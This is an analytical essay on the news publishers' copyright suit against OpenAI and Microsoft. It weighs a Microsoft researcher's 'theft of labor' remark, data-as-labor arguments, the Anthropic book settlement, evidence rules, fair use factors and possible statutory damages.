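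The charge of labor theft fits the plaintiffs' staff reporters less well than it fits forum users and freelancers who kept their rights. The Times paid its reporters for their articles, so if anyone went unpaid when OpenAI used that work, it was the newspaper.

Even if all three claims are true, the conclusion does not follow. A cook who learns a dish from a free recipe blog and sells it in his restaurant also profits from someone's unpaid work without asking, and nobody would call him a thief. The argument also needs the premise that using the results of people's work without permission or payment means taking their labor.

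In *AI Art is Theft*, the philosopher Goetze (2024) argued that training image generators is a theft of labor. Goetze thought this was the artists' best complaint against AI companies, and that neither heist, in which someone removes an object from its owner, nor plagiarism, in which someone takes credit for another person's work, was the main problem. The argument comes from John Locke, who held that people own themselves, therefore own their labor, and therefore own what they make from materials they had a right to use. On this view, an AI developer is like a baker who does real work to make a cake but has no right to the grain, which was stolen from a farmer.

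If the argument succeeds, it also applies to text, and Goetze named ChatGPT, Bing and Copilot among the products it would condemn. But it is a moral argument, not a legal one, and the US Supreme Court decided in 1991 that hard work alone is not enough for copyright protection.

### Data as labor

Locke uses labor to justify a property right. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Goff and colleagues, 2018) takes a different view. It argues that technology companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's online lives that the companies may collect and own, and that they should treat producing data as work instead. Jaron Lanier and Glen Weyl, two of its five authors, were at Microsoft at the time, before Hecht joined, and the paper thanks Satya Nadella for his encouragement.

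Their case was mainly economic. If nobody pays for data, the people with the most expertise have little reason to supply it, and AI systems learn from whatever others give away. Paying for data would improve its quality and spread the gains from AI more widely. It might also give people a new source of income and dignity if machines took over other jobs.

Treating data as property rather than labor would lead to different remedies. An owner, who may be a publisher, gets paid for selling or licensing a finished thing. A worker has a continuing relationship with the buyer and can join with others to bargain over pay and conditions. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues thought bargaining was essential because of monopsony, in which one buyer is so dominant that sellers have to accept its price. As evidence, they cited their own unfinished research on a Microsoft program that gave people loyalty points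 for searching with Bing. Changing the reward had very little effect on how much active users searched, so a company in that position could pay almost nothing and still get the data. They proposed more competition between companies, new labor laws, and data unions that could call strikes.

The paper describes the exchange of free data for free services as a bad barter, not as theft. That is a fair description of Google or Facebook, but it fits scraping poorly. Someone who answered programming questions on a forum in 2015 got nothing from OpenAI in exchange. Hecht's charge is therefore stronger against AI training than against the services that Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues mostly had in mind.

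Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, asked whether "labor" is an accurate label for producing data. People usually think of work as effortful and necessary, not leisure, and most of what they do online doesn't feel like that. But labor law exists largely because a single worker has little power against an employer, and a single user has just as little against a platform. Jonker concluded that this similarity justified exploring data unions and strikes, whatever people feel about the word. Writing a news article or a computer program counts as labor by both standards, effort and weak bargaining power, while clicking meets only the second. Since developers train language models mainly on things people wrote, Hecht had good grounds for calling that writing labor.

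Some critics of AI see property rights as a distraction. An essay from Verso Books argues that artists should fight over labor instead. It disagrees with the writer Anna Funder and the law professor Julia Powles, who described AI as founded on "what appears to be an extraordinarily brazen criminal enterprise" and favor stronger copyright enforcement. Such enforcement would help the news plaintiffs but do little for a reporter whose employer owns the articles.

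### Objections to the word "theft"

Theft normally leaves the victim without something. *Changing the Conversation on Art + AI* (Bonner, 2026) recounts that the artist Molly Crabapple called generative AI "the greatest art heist in history" on *60 Minutes* and compared it to stealing paintings from a museum. Unlike a robbed museum, though, the artists still have their pictures. Goetze conceded that the heist claim is literally false, but argued that the wrong is using what belongs to someone without their consent. A student who secretly copies a classmate's notes, for example, wrongs the classmate even though the classmate still has them.

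That example shows that copying can be wrong, but many people would call it cheating rather than theft. A closer comparison is a passenger who leaves a taxi without paying. Most people would say the passenger stole the ride, even though the driver still has the car. But the driver was working for the passenger, and nobody wrote forum posts at OpenAI's request.

Writers may also lose future income to a model that replaces them. This worry prompted Jack Clark's 2020 memo at OpenAI, in which he warned that the company could become a symbol of Silicon Valley "leaving a mess on the carpet". The harm is serious, but a model trained entirely on licensed work could cause it too, and Goetze accepted that royalties would not remove it. So the fact that makers keep their work is a good objection to calling training "theft", but a much weaker one to the claim that companies owe them money.

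Another objection is that everyone learns from published work. Kandpal and Raffel, who want companies to pay for training data, give the example of a software engineer who reads a blog post about the programming language Rust, makes her employer's product much faster and gets a raise, but owes the blogger nothing. If people may learn from whatever they can read, critics have to explain why a company may not train a model on the same material.

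Goetze answered that artists share their work expecting other artists to study it, and are happy about that, but until recently few knew that companies were collecting it to train AI. Hecht made the same point when he remarked that almost no one intended their content for this use. Goetze added that a person studies a limited number of works and produces new ones slowly, while an image generator draws on as many as billions of pictures and can flood the market.

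The point about expectations is persuasive for anything people posted before about 2022, but weaker for what they post now, when most of them know about AI training. Scale makes the effects worse and may justify special rules for AI, but it doesn't obviously turn an innocent act into theft.

Much of the data also came with permission. Wikipedia's editors and many programmers release their work under open licenses, and older books are in the public domain. Kandpal and Raffel point to collections of such text containing hundreds of billions to trillions of words, and say the permission arguably reduces what a developer owes. The accusation of theft mostly fails for this material, although some licenses require credit.

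But a news site may let everyone read an article and still reserve the rights to other uses of it. Website owners can put up a file asking crawlers to stay away, and Kandpal and Raffel cite evidence that AI companies routinely ignored such requests. Taking the material anyway is closer to theft than using a page whose owner never objected.

Consent matters to some people who use the word "theft". In *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026), an interview study with queer artists, participants described AI development as "stealing" and "theft", and one said that a model trained on a "consensual dataset" would be more ethical. But not all the artists thought consent would settle their other objections.

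Another objection is that one person's data adds very little. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, a 2,000-word blog post is worth about $4, and removing it from the training data would probably make no difference noticeable to users. In a competitive labor market, pay tends towards the value that one more worker adds, so treating data as labor could justify paying most people almost nothing. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues accepted that extra data soon adds little to any one simple task, but argued that larger datasets let models take on harder tasks, so the value of extra data may fall only gradually.

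Small amounts can also add up. A bank clerk who takes one cent from each of a million accounts has stolen $10,000. But those cents belonged to the customers, and the dispute is over whether writers have a similar claim on AI companies. The objection is mainly a reason not to pay each contributor separately, and it doesn't rule out a common fund.

Finally, the public benefits from AI, and the contributors are part of the public. Compulsory payment could also mean that only the richest companies can afford to develop AI. Kandpal and Raffel compared the estimated cost of training data with annual revenue at ten organizations and found that the cost exceeded 10% of revenue at eight and 100% at three. They suggested royalties to avoid this problem, because a small company would pay only as its income grew.

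A public benefit is a good reason to allow training, but it does little to justify not paying for the data. When a government takes land for a road, it compensates the owner, even though the owner can use the road too. Goetze also pointed out that the benefits are uneven, since large technology companies gain the most while artists with little money lose work.

A practice can be unfair without being theft or even illegal. *ARTificial*, an essay in the *Yale Law Journal*, criticizes the public debate about AI for confusing what is unethical with what is against the law. "Unpaid use of people's work" would describe most training more accurately than "theft of labor". "Theft" fits best where a company took a copy it should have bought.

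### What Anthropic paid for pirated books

The AI company Anthropic did this when it downloaded millions of books from pirate websites. Authors sued, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. A judge approved the settlement on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). It is one of the few public prices for a large number of works, and the basic calculation is simple:

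- $1.5 billion ÷ 482,460 eligible works = about $3,109 a work
- $1.5 billion − $122.5 million in fees and costs = about $1,377.5 million
- $1,377.5 million ÷ 440,490 works with a claim = about $3,127 a work

The last two lines use figures from Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). If a trade publisher still holds the rights to a book, it normally gets half, which leaves the author about $1,564. The publisher Bloomsbury had 14,087 titles on the list and could receive around $21 million. The money goes to rights holders as well as authors, as one would expect when the claim is about property. Several appeals were pending by early September and could delay payments.

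The $3,127 is not a price for training, because an earlier ruling in the case found that training on the books was lawful but taking them from pirate sites was not, as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports. Fortune's headline says that Anthropic used the books to train its chatbot, Claude, but Anthropic says that neither pirate collection was in the training data of any model it released commercially. If so, the company paid for acquiring and keeping copies, and the authors got nothing for any part their books played in its products.

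The price per work also depended on how many works qualified. As many as seven million at first seemed eligible, according to Publishers Weekly (2025), but most did not meet the requirements. Spread over seven million works, the same $1.5 billion would come to about $214 each. The two sides also negotiated knowing that copyright law sets damages at $750 to $150,000 a work for willful infringement. The settlement reflects the risks of a trial more than the value of a book to an AI company.

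### "Largest in human history"

Slavery and other forced labor are the obvious comparison for Hecht's superlative claim, which he probably hedged. Whether the claim holds depends on whether one counts people, hours or money.

Hecht may have been right by number of people. He and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that hundreds of millions of people produce content for AI models. By comparison, the 1860 US census counted just under four million enslaved people. Onmanorama (2024) reports an International Labour Organization estimate that 27.6 million people worldwide were in forced labor on any given day in 2021.

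However, each person loses far less to AI training than to forced labor. If 200 million people shared Kandpal and Raffel's $10 billion, each would get a single payment of $50. The ILO found that exploiters make an average of about $3,600 a year from each victim in most forms of forced labor, and more than $27,000 in forced sex work.

The result is different when labor is measured in hours. At $3.85 an hour, $10 billion pays for 2.6 billion hours of typing, and if real writers took ten times as long, the total would be 26 billion. About 3.5 million people were enslaved in the United States at any time in the 1850s. If half of them worked 3,000 hours a year, they did more than 50 billion hours of unpaid work in that decade, and slavery lasted for centuries in many countries. Larger training datasets would narrow the gap, but they would have to be enormous to close it.

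Money is the least reliable measure because the total depends on the price assigned to each word. Kandpal and Raffel's $10 billion corresponds to about 4.7 trillion words, and the table gives three valuations of them. The settlement calculation assumes 70,000 words per book.

| Basis for the price | Price per word | Total for 4.7 trillion words |
|---|---|---|
| Typing at the median minimum wage | $0.002 | $10 billion |
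| Anthropic settlement | $0.045 | $209 billion |
| Cost of producing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* | $0.80 | $3.7 trillion |

The ILO puts the illegal profits from forced labor in the private economy at $236 billion a year, according to JURIST's *UN agency reports forced labor generates US$236B illegal profits per year* (2024). The training text would be worth slightly less than one year of those profits at the settlement price and almost 16 years of them at the encyclopedia price. But most web pages are nothing like encyclopedia articles, and a penalty for piracy is a poor guide to the price of a forum post. The profits from forced labor also recur every year, while the table prices a single dataset once.

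Human Trafficking Search's *Profits and Poverty* describes the $236 billion as wages "effectively stolen" from workers, which is close to Hecht's language. But the 1930 international convention defines forced labor as work exacted "under the menace of any penalty" from a person who has not volunteered. AI companies threatened nobody and used writing that people had already chosen to do. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues also mentioned slavery, as a system that treated work as a master's possession, but did not suggest that unpaid data was a comparable wrong. Hecht's superlative is plausible only as a claim about how many people's work the companies used.

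## What does the remark count for in the lawsuit?

The publishers can probably use Hecht's words as evidence against Microsoft, but they do little to show that Microsoft infringed anyone's copyright. Infringement depends on what the company copied, why, and how the copying affected the market for the originals. The publishers have better evidence of that market effect from people who ran the products. Hecht's remarks could matter more if the case reaches damages, because the law allows larger awards against a company that knew it was infringing.

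### Using an employee's words against the employer

American courts usually exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court that someone offers as proof of what it asserts. But Rule 801(d)(2)(D) of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets the publishers use an employee's statement against the employer if the employee made it while working there and it concerned a matter within the scope of the job. The rule doesn't require the company to have approved the statement, so Microsoft's reply to the press that Hecht was not speaking for the company doesn't keep his words out of court.

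In a fuller answer to the court, Microsoft described Hecht as a research academic who was not a decision maker and whom it employed "to present divergent and asymmetric perspectives", according to Parekh. His not being a decision maker may help Microsoft, because New York's federal courts have sometimes asked, mostly in employment disputes, whether the speaker at least advised on the decision in question. The description of his role helps the publishers, because if Microsoft employed him to present such perspectives, doing so was within the scope of his job. Microsoft's description is a better reason to give his words little weight, since a company that pays someone to disagree with it will have records of his disagreements.

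The rule works only against the speaker's own employer. Hecht did not work for OpenAI, so the publishers would need another ground for using his words against it. A judge can consider the remark against Microsoft alone, but a jury that hears the phrase "largest theft of labor in human history" in a joint trial might also hold it against OpenAI. Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value, and Microsoft would have a good case for excluding that phrase. If the quotations are misleading out of context, Rule 106 would also let Microsoft introduce more of the documents.

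On a request for summary judgment, a judge must draw reasonable inferences in favor of the side that opposes it. The publishers quote Hecht to support their own request, so Judge Stein should resolve doubts about Hecht's meaning in Microsoft's favor. When he considers Microsoft's request, he should resolve them in the publishers' favor.

### A scientist's opinion on fair use

Reporters disagree about what Hecht thought would make a "mockery" of fair use. According to an Ars Technica article quoted in *Unsealed documents show Microsoft, OpenAI executives all too aware of ethical concerns* (Moren, 2026), he meant the plan to scrape news widely, which implies that he thought the companies' conduct was not fair use. According to Parekh, he meant the companies winning the case, which implies that he thought they might win and disliked what their victory would do to the rule.

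Neither opinion binds Judge Stein. Courts do not let witnesses, even law professors, tell them what the law requires, because that is the judge's job. In *Google v. Oracle* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a jury may settle disputed facts about fair use, but that whether a use is fair is ultimately a legal question for judges. Even a memo from Microsoft's top lawyer could not have settled that question. Employees can still give useful evidence about facts, such as what the company copied or how often people click on links.

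### Why "theft of labor" is not a copyright claim

Copyright protects an author's expression, not the labor behind it. Suppose a reporter spends six months proving that a mayor took bribes. A rival newspaper can report the bribes the next morning in its own words and owe nothing, although discovering them took most of the labor. If the rival copies the article's paragraphs, it may be infringing, even if the reporter wrote them in ten minutes.

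OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), its September request for judgment, opens with this point. OpenAI's lawyers quoted the Supreme Court's 1991 statement that copyright's primary objective "is not to reward the labor of authors" and added that people who expend "sweat or shoe-leather" to report facts do not get a monopoly on them. Taken literally, Hecht's phrase about labor could help the defendants, because it describes a loss that copyright law does not protect against.

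American law was once closer to Hecht's view. In 1918 the Supreme Court ruled against a news agency that had taken a rival's fresh reports, accusing it of trying to "reap where it has not sown". Later courts severely narrowed this doctrine, called misappropriation. The Times and the Daily News group brought a misappropriation claim, their closest claim to "theft of labor", but Judge Stein dismissed it in 2025 because federal copyright law overrides it.

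"Theft" is an imprecise word for copyright infringement. In *Dowling v. United States* (1985), the Supreme Court refused to treat unauthorized Elvis Presley records as stolen goods under a federal criminal law, partly because copying does not keep the owner from using the copyright.

### The four factors

**Purpose and character.** OpenAI argues that journalists wrote the articles to engage readers, while it used them to extract patterns of language and facts about the world. In their October response, summarized in PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers argue that training models and grounding chatbot answers both serve the original purpose of delivering news. They also say the defendants' own experts admit that the models did not need news articles to generalize, which would weaken the justification for copying them.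 Hecht's remarks that people had not intended this use or been paid for it add almost nothing here, because people who rely on fair use usually haven't asked permission or paid.

**Nature of the work.** Courts allow more copying from factual works than from fiction. OpenAI points out that the works in dispute include sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics. Hecht was writing about people's work in general, so his remarks aren't relevant to this factor.

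Hecht's phrase "hoovering up" fairly describes copying whole articles, but the publishers don't need his remark to prove that this copying happened. OpenAI mainly argues that copying entire articles was reasonable for training because it designed its models not to display them.

Hecht's supply-chain remark, about the threat to creators' economic stability, is the only one that clearly bears on a fair use factor, the effect on the market. But only some kinds of economic harm count against fair use. A scathing review can destroy a book's sales and still be fair use, because nobody reads the review instead of the book. Hecht doesn't distinguish there between writers who lose income because a chatbot replaces their articles and those who lose it for other reasons. The publishers need evidence that the products replace their work or deprive them of license fees.

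Hecht's statement that almost no one intended their content for AI might also help the publishers outside the four factors. OpenAI argues that they gave implied permission for Browse, ChatGPT's web-browsing feature, by not blocking it. It announced the feature and explained how to block it in March 2023. Times employees discussed the announcement nine days later, but the newspaper waited nearly a year to block it, according to PPC Land. The publishers respond that copyright is not an "opt out" system and that they had objected in other ways, including in their terms of use. Hecht's statement fits their position but is weak evidence, because he was writing about people in general and not about what these five publishers knew.

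### What OpenAI's executives wrote

Nick Turley's statements help the publishers most because he led the ChatGPT team and was writing about the product's effect on the market, which courts weigh under the fourth fair use factor. Parekh, drawing on The New York Times, reports that Turley used the phrase "existential threat" in a June 2023 memo. In February 2024, Turley wrote that the products "are largely substitutive, period" and would become more so as they improved. According to Katz, the publishers argue that such warnings show the companies knew their products would compete with journalism. Turley's memos count directly against OpenAI, whereas Hecht's count against Microsoft.

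In a 2020 message reported by Colliander, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, observed that the models were especially good at predicting the text of news articles, which suggests that they had learned from a lot of news text. In another exchange, an OpenAI researcher told him about "a hack to get around nytimes paywall", and he replied "ah nice". That exchange concerns how OpenAI obtained articles, but his reply does not show that he ordered anyone to use the hack or that the company trained on articles obtained with it.

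OpenAI has a strong legal answer to Turley's memos. In 2015 the Second Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Stein's, ruled that Google could scan whole books and show short snippets of them. The court accepted that an author might lose a sale when a snippet satisfied someone who only needed a historical fact, but it held that such a loss generally doesn't count because nobody owns facts. Turley's word "substitutive" doesn't distinguish between supplying the same facts and copying the wording. A person who asks ChatGPT who won last night's game may no longer visit a newspaper's website, even though the answer copies none of the newspaper's sentences.

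### Disputed evidence of harm

OpenAI also argues that its models almost never repeat articles. Its expert searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 cases of verbatim copying, or 0.00012%. The publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts to try to make the models copy. OpenAI says they obtained parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works and, on average, less than 4.4% of the text of each of those works. PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) describes an October filing in which OpenAI relied on the 24 cases again.

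These numbers depend heavily on what counts as copying. Microsoft's figure of about 0.7% for Copilot, based on shared runs of 16 words, is roughly 6,000 times higher than OpenAI's. The two companies studied different products and probably used different definitions, so neither figure is a general rate of copying by chatbots.

OpenAI's economist, Avi Goldfarb, studied individual users and found that adopting ChatGPT had no effect on their visits to the publishers' sites. OpenAI says the publishers' experts criticized his analysis but produced no data analysis of their own showing that ChatGPT had reduced traffic. It also notes that the Times passed its goal of 12 million subscribers in 2025, but this is weaker evidence because the newspaper might have grown faster without ChatGPT. Goldfarb's study does not cover Copilot, for which Microsoft's own records show large falls in clicks compared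 with ordinary Bing searches.

More than 95% of the Times articles in dispute appeared before OpenAI was founded in 2015. OpenAI argues that learning facts from these old articles would not reduce demand for today's news. This is a good argument about training on the archive, but it applies poorly to a chatbot that fetches this morning's articles.

The publishers also rely on market dilution, the theory that large volumes of AI-generated text can damage the market for human writing even if none of it copies a particular article. They estimate that generating a million 500-word articles with OpenAI's models would cost about $6,800, or less than a cent each, according to PPC Land. The Times spends close to $2 billion a year to produce about half a million works, or roughly $4,000 each. If Judge Stein accepts the theory, Hecht's supply-chain remark becomes more relevant, because the publishers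 would no longer have to tie every loss to copied wording.

Lost license fees are another possible harm. The Second Circuit counts them when the licensing market is traditional, reasonable or likely to develop. Nadella testified that companies should license paywalled content, according to PayAuthors' summary of the publishers' brief. But PayAuthors' *Microsoft asks the court to deny the authors summary judgment* (2026) reports that Microsoft argued in the book authors' case in October that there is no legally relevant market for training licenses. Microsoft's marketplace for publishers does not directly contradict that argument, because it pays for grounding, not training. Microsoft could quote Hecht's complaint about the lack of ways to share value as evidence that no such market existed when he wrote.

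### Good faith, knowledge and damages

According to Colliander, the publishers' lawyer, Steven Lieberman, said the new evidence shows for the first time that OpenAI and Microsoft realized they were doing something wrong. Before these documents became public, he had already said the companies were profiting "from stealing the original content of newspapers", as quoted in OPB's *Judge allows New York Times copyright case against OpenAI to go forward* (2025). "Wrong" could mean immoral, illegal or bad for business. Hecht's quoted words mostly support "immoral", while Turley's memos mostly support "bad for business".

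Courts have disagreed about whether good faith matters to fair use. In 1985, the Supreme Court weighed a magazine's knowing use of a stolen manuscript of Gerald Ford's memoirs against a finding of fair use. In *Google v. Oracle*, it said there was good reason to doubt that bad faith has any role. The Second Circuit treated bad faith as one consideration in a 2004 case but still found the use fair. Judge Stein can therefore consider the companies' motives, but he is unlikely to decide the case on them.

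The Copyright Alliance, which supports the publishers and authors, argues that knowingly using pirated material should weigh heavily against fair use. That argument concerns how a company got its copies, not whether a researcher disapproved of the practice, so the paywall message to Brockman is more relevant to it than anything Hecht wrote.

Knowledge has a clearer role in damages. Someone who copies a photograph in the honest belief that it is free to use is still liable for infringement. But a copyright owner who registered a work in time can choose statutory damages, which range from $750 to $30,000 per work in ordinary cases and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful, meaning that the infringer knew it was infringing or recklessly disregarded the risk.

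Hecht's "mockery" remark is his most useful one for proving this, but it has several weaknesses:

- He could object to a practice without knowing that it was illegal.
- His "hoovering up" document dates from 2023, after OpenAI had trained GPT-3 and the first version of ChatGPT. If the "mockery" remark is equally recent, it cannot show what Microsoft knew at that time.
- If nobody with power over the decisions read his documents, the publishers will struggle to show that his views were the company's knowledge.
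- Two federal judges ruled for AI companies on training in 2025, so Microsoft can argue that its belief in fair use was reasonable.

The amount also depends on whether each article or each newspaper issue counts as one work. The publishers want damages for each article. The table applies the legal limits to the 6,030,928 articles that the Times asserts, and then to one issue a day from 1928 through 2024.

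| Works counted | Minimum, at $750 | Maximum if not willful, at $30,000 | Maximum if willful, at $150,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,030,928 articles | $4.5 billion | $181 billion | $905 billion |
| About 35,400 issues | $27 million | $1.1 billion | $5.3 billion |

These totals assume that the Times proves infringement of every work and qualifies for statutory damages on all of them, which is unlikely. Willfulness raises the maximum fivefold, but counting each article as a work, instead of each issue, multiplies every figure by about 170. The publishers have much more to gain from a ruling on how to count works than from proving what Microsoft knew.

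### Other rulings and official views

In June 2025, before Anthropic settled *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use. Two days later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the AI company, but mainly because the authors made weak arguments and offered little evidence of harm. He described market dilution as a potentially winning argument and wrote that markets for news might be especially vulnerable to it. Both OpenAI and the publishers can therefore cite *Kadrey*.

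The Times says both cases differ from its own because the authors who sued did not show that AI output competed with their books, according to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026). Both rulings came from trial judges in California, so they do not bind Judge Stein, who has to follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit.

The first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use sided with the copyright owner. On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit upheld a ruling against Ross Intelligence, which had used legal summaries from Thomson Reuters to train a competing search engine. The court called the dispute an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*. The publishers will welcome the court's emphasis on a competing product, but Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark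 Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026) points out that Ross's system did not generate new content. This ruling does not bind Judge Stein either.

The US Copyright Office and the Justice Department disagree about whether AI training is fair use. In a May 2025 report, the Copyright Office concluded that some training is, but that making commercial use of vast amounts of protected work to produce competing content "goes beyond established fair use boundaries", especially if the company got the works illegally. It also accepted market dilution as a kind of harm. Axios reports that the Justice Department took the companies' side on 3 September 2026, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. Neither view binds Judge Stein, though he may find either persuasive.

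In a brief of 29 October supporting neither side, the Wikimedia Foundation agreed that training the models behind ChatGPT was probably fair use, but argued that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

### Where the case stands in December 2026

Judge Stein had not ruled on the summary judgment requests by early December. Both defendants had asked for oral argument, but there were no reports of a hearing. On 6 November, Stein accepted 56 briefs from outside groups and individuals (Hendrix, 2026, *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*). In September, Axios expected a decision within months on whether all or part of the case should go to trial in 2027.

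The judge could find training fair and grounding unfair, or leave some questions to a jury, because the publishers asked for separate rulings on how the companies acquired articles, trained on them and used them to ground answers. For now, the publishers are pressing their claims about grounding and chatbot output only against Microsoft. Their similar claims against OpenAI are on hold until the court decides whether to penalize OpenAI for its conduct during discovery. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported in March that a magistrate judge had postponed that decision and ordered OpenAI to hand over parts of Brockman's journal and 88 million output logs.

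On 4 December the Second Circuit revived a separate lawsuit against OpenAI by the news site Raw Story over the removal of copyright notices from articles used in training (Raw Story, 2026). A trial judge had dismissed the case in 2024, finding that the publisher had not shown the kind of injury needed to sue. The news plaintiffs in this lawsuit also allege that OpenAI's software stripped the copyright notices from more than 99% of their articles.
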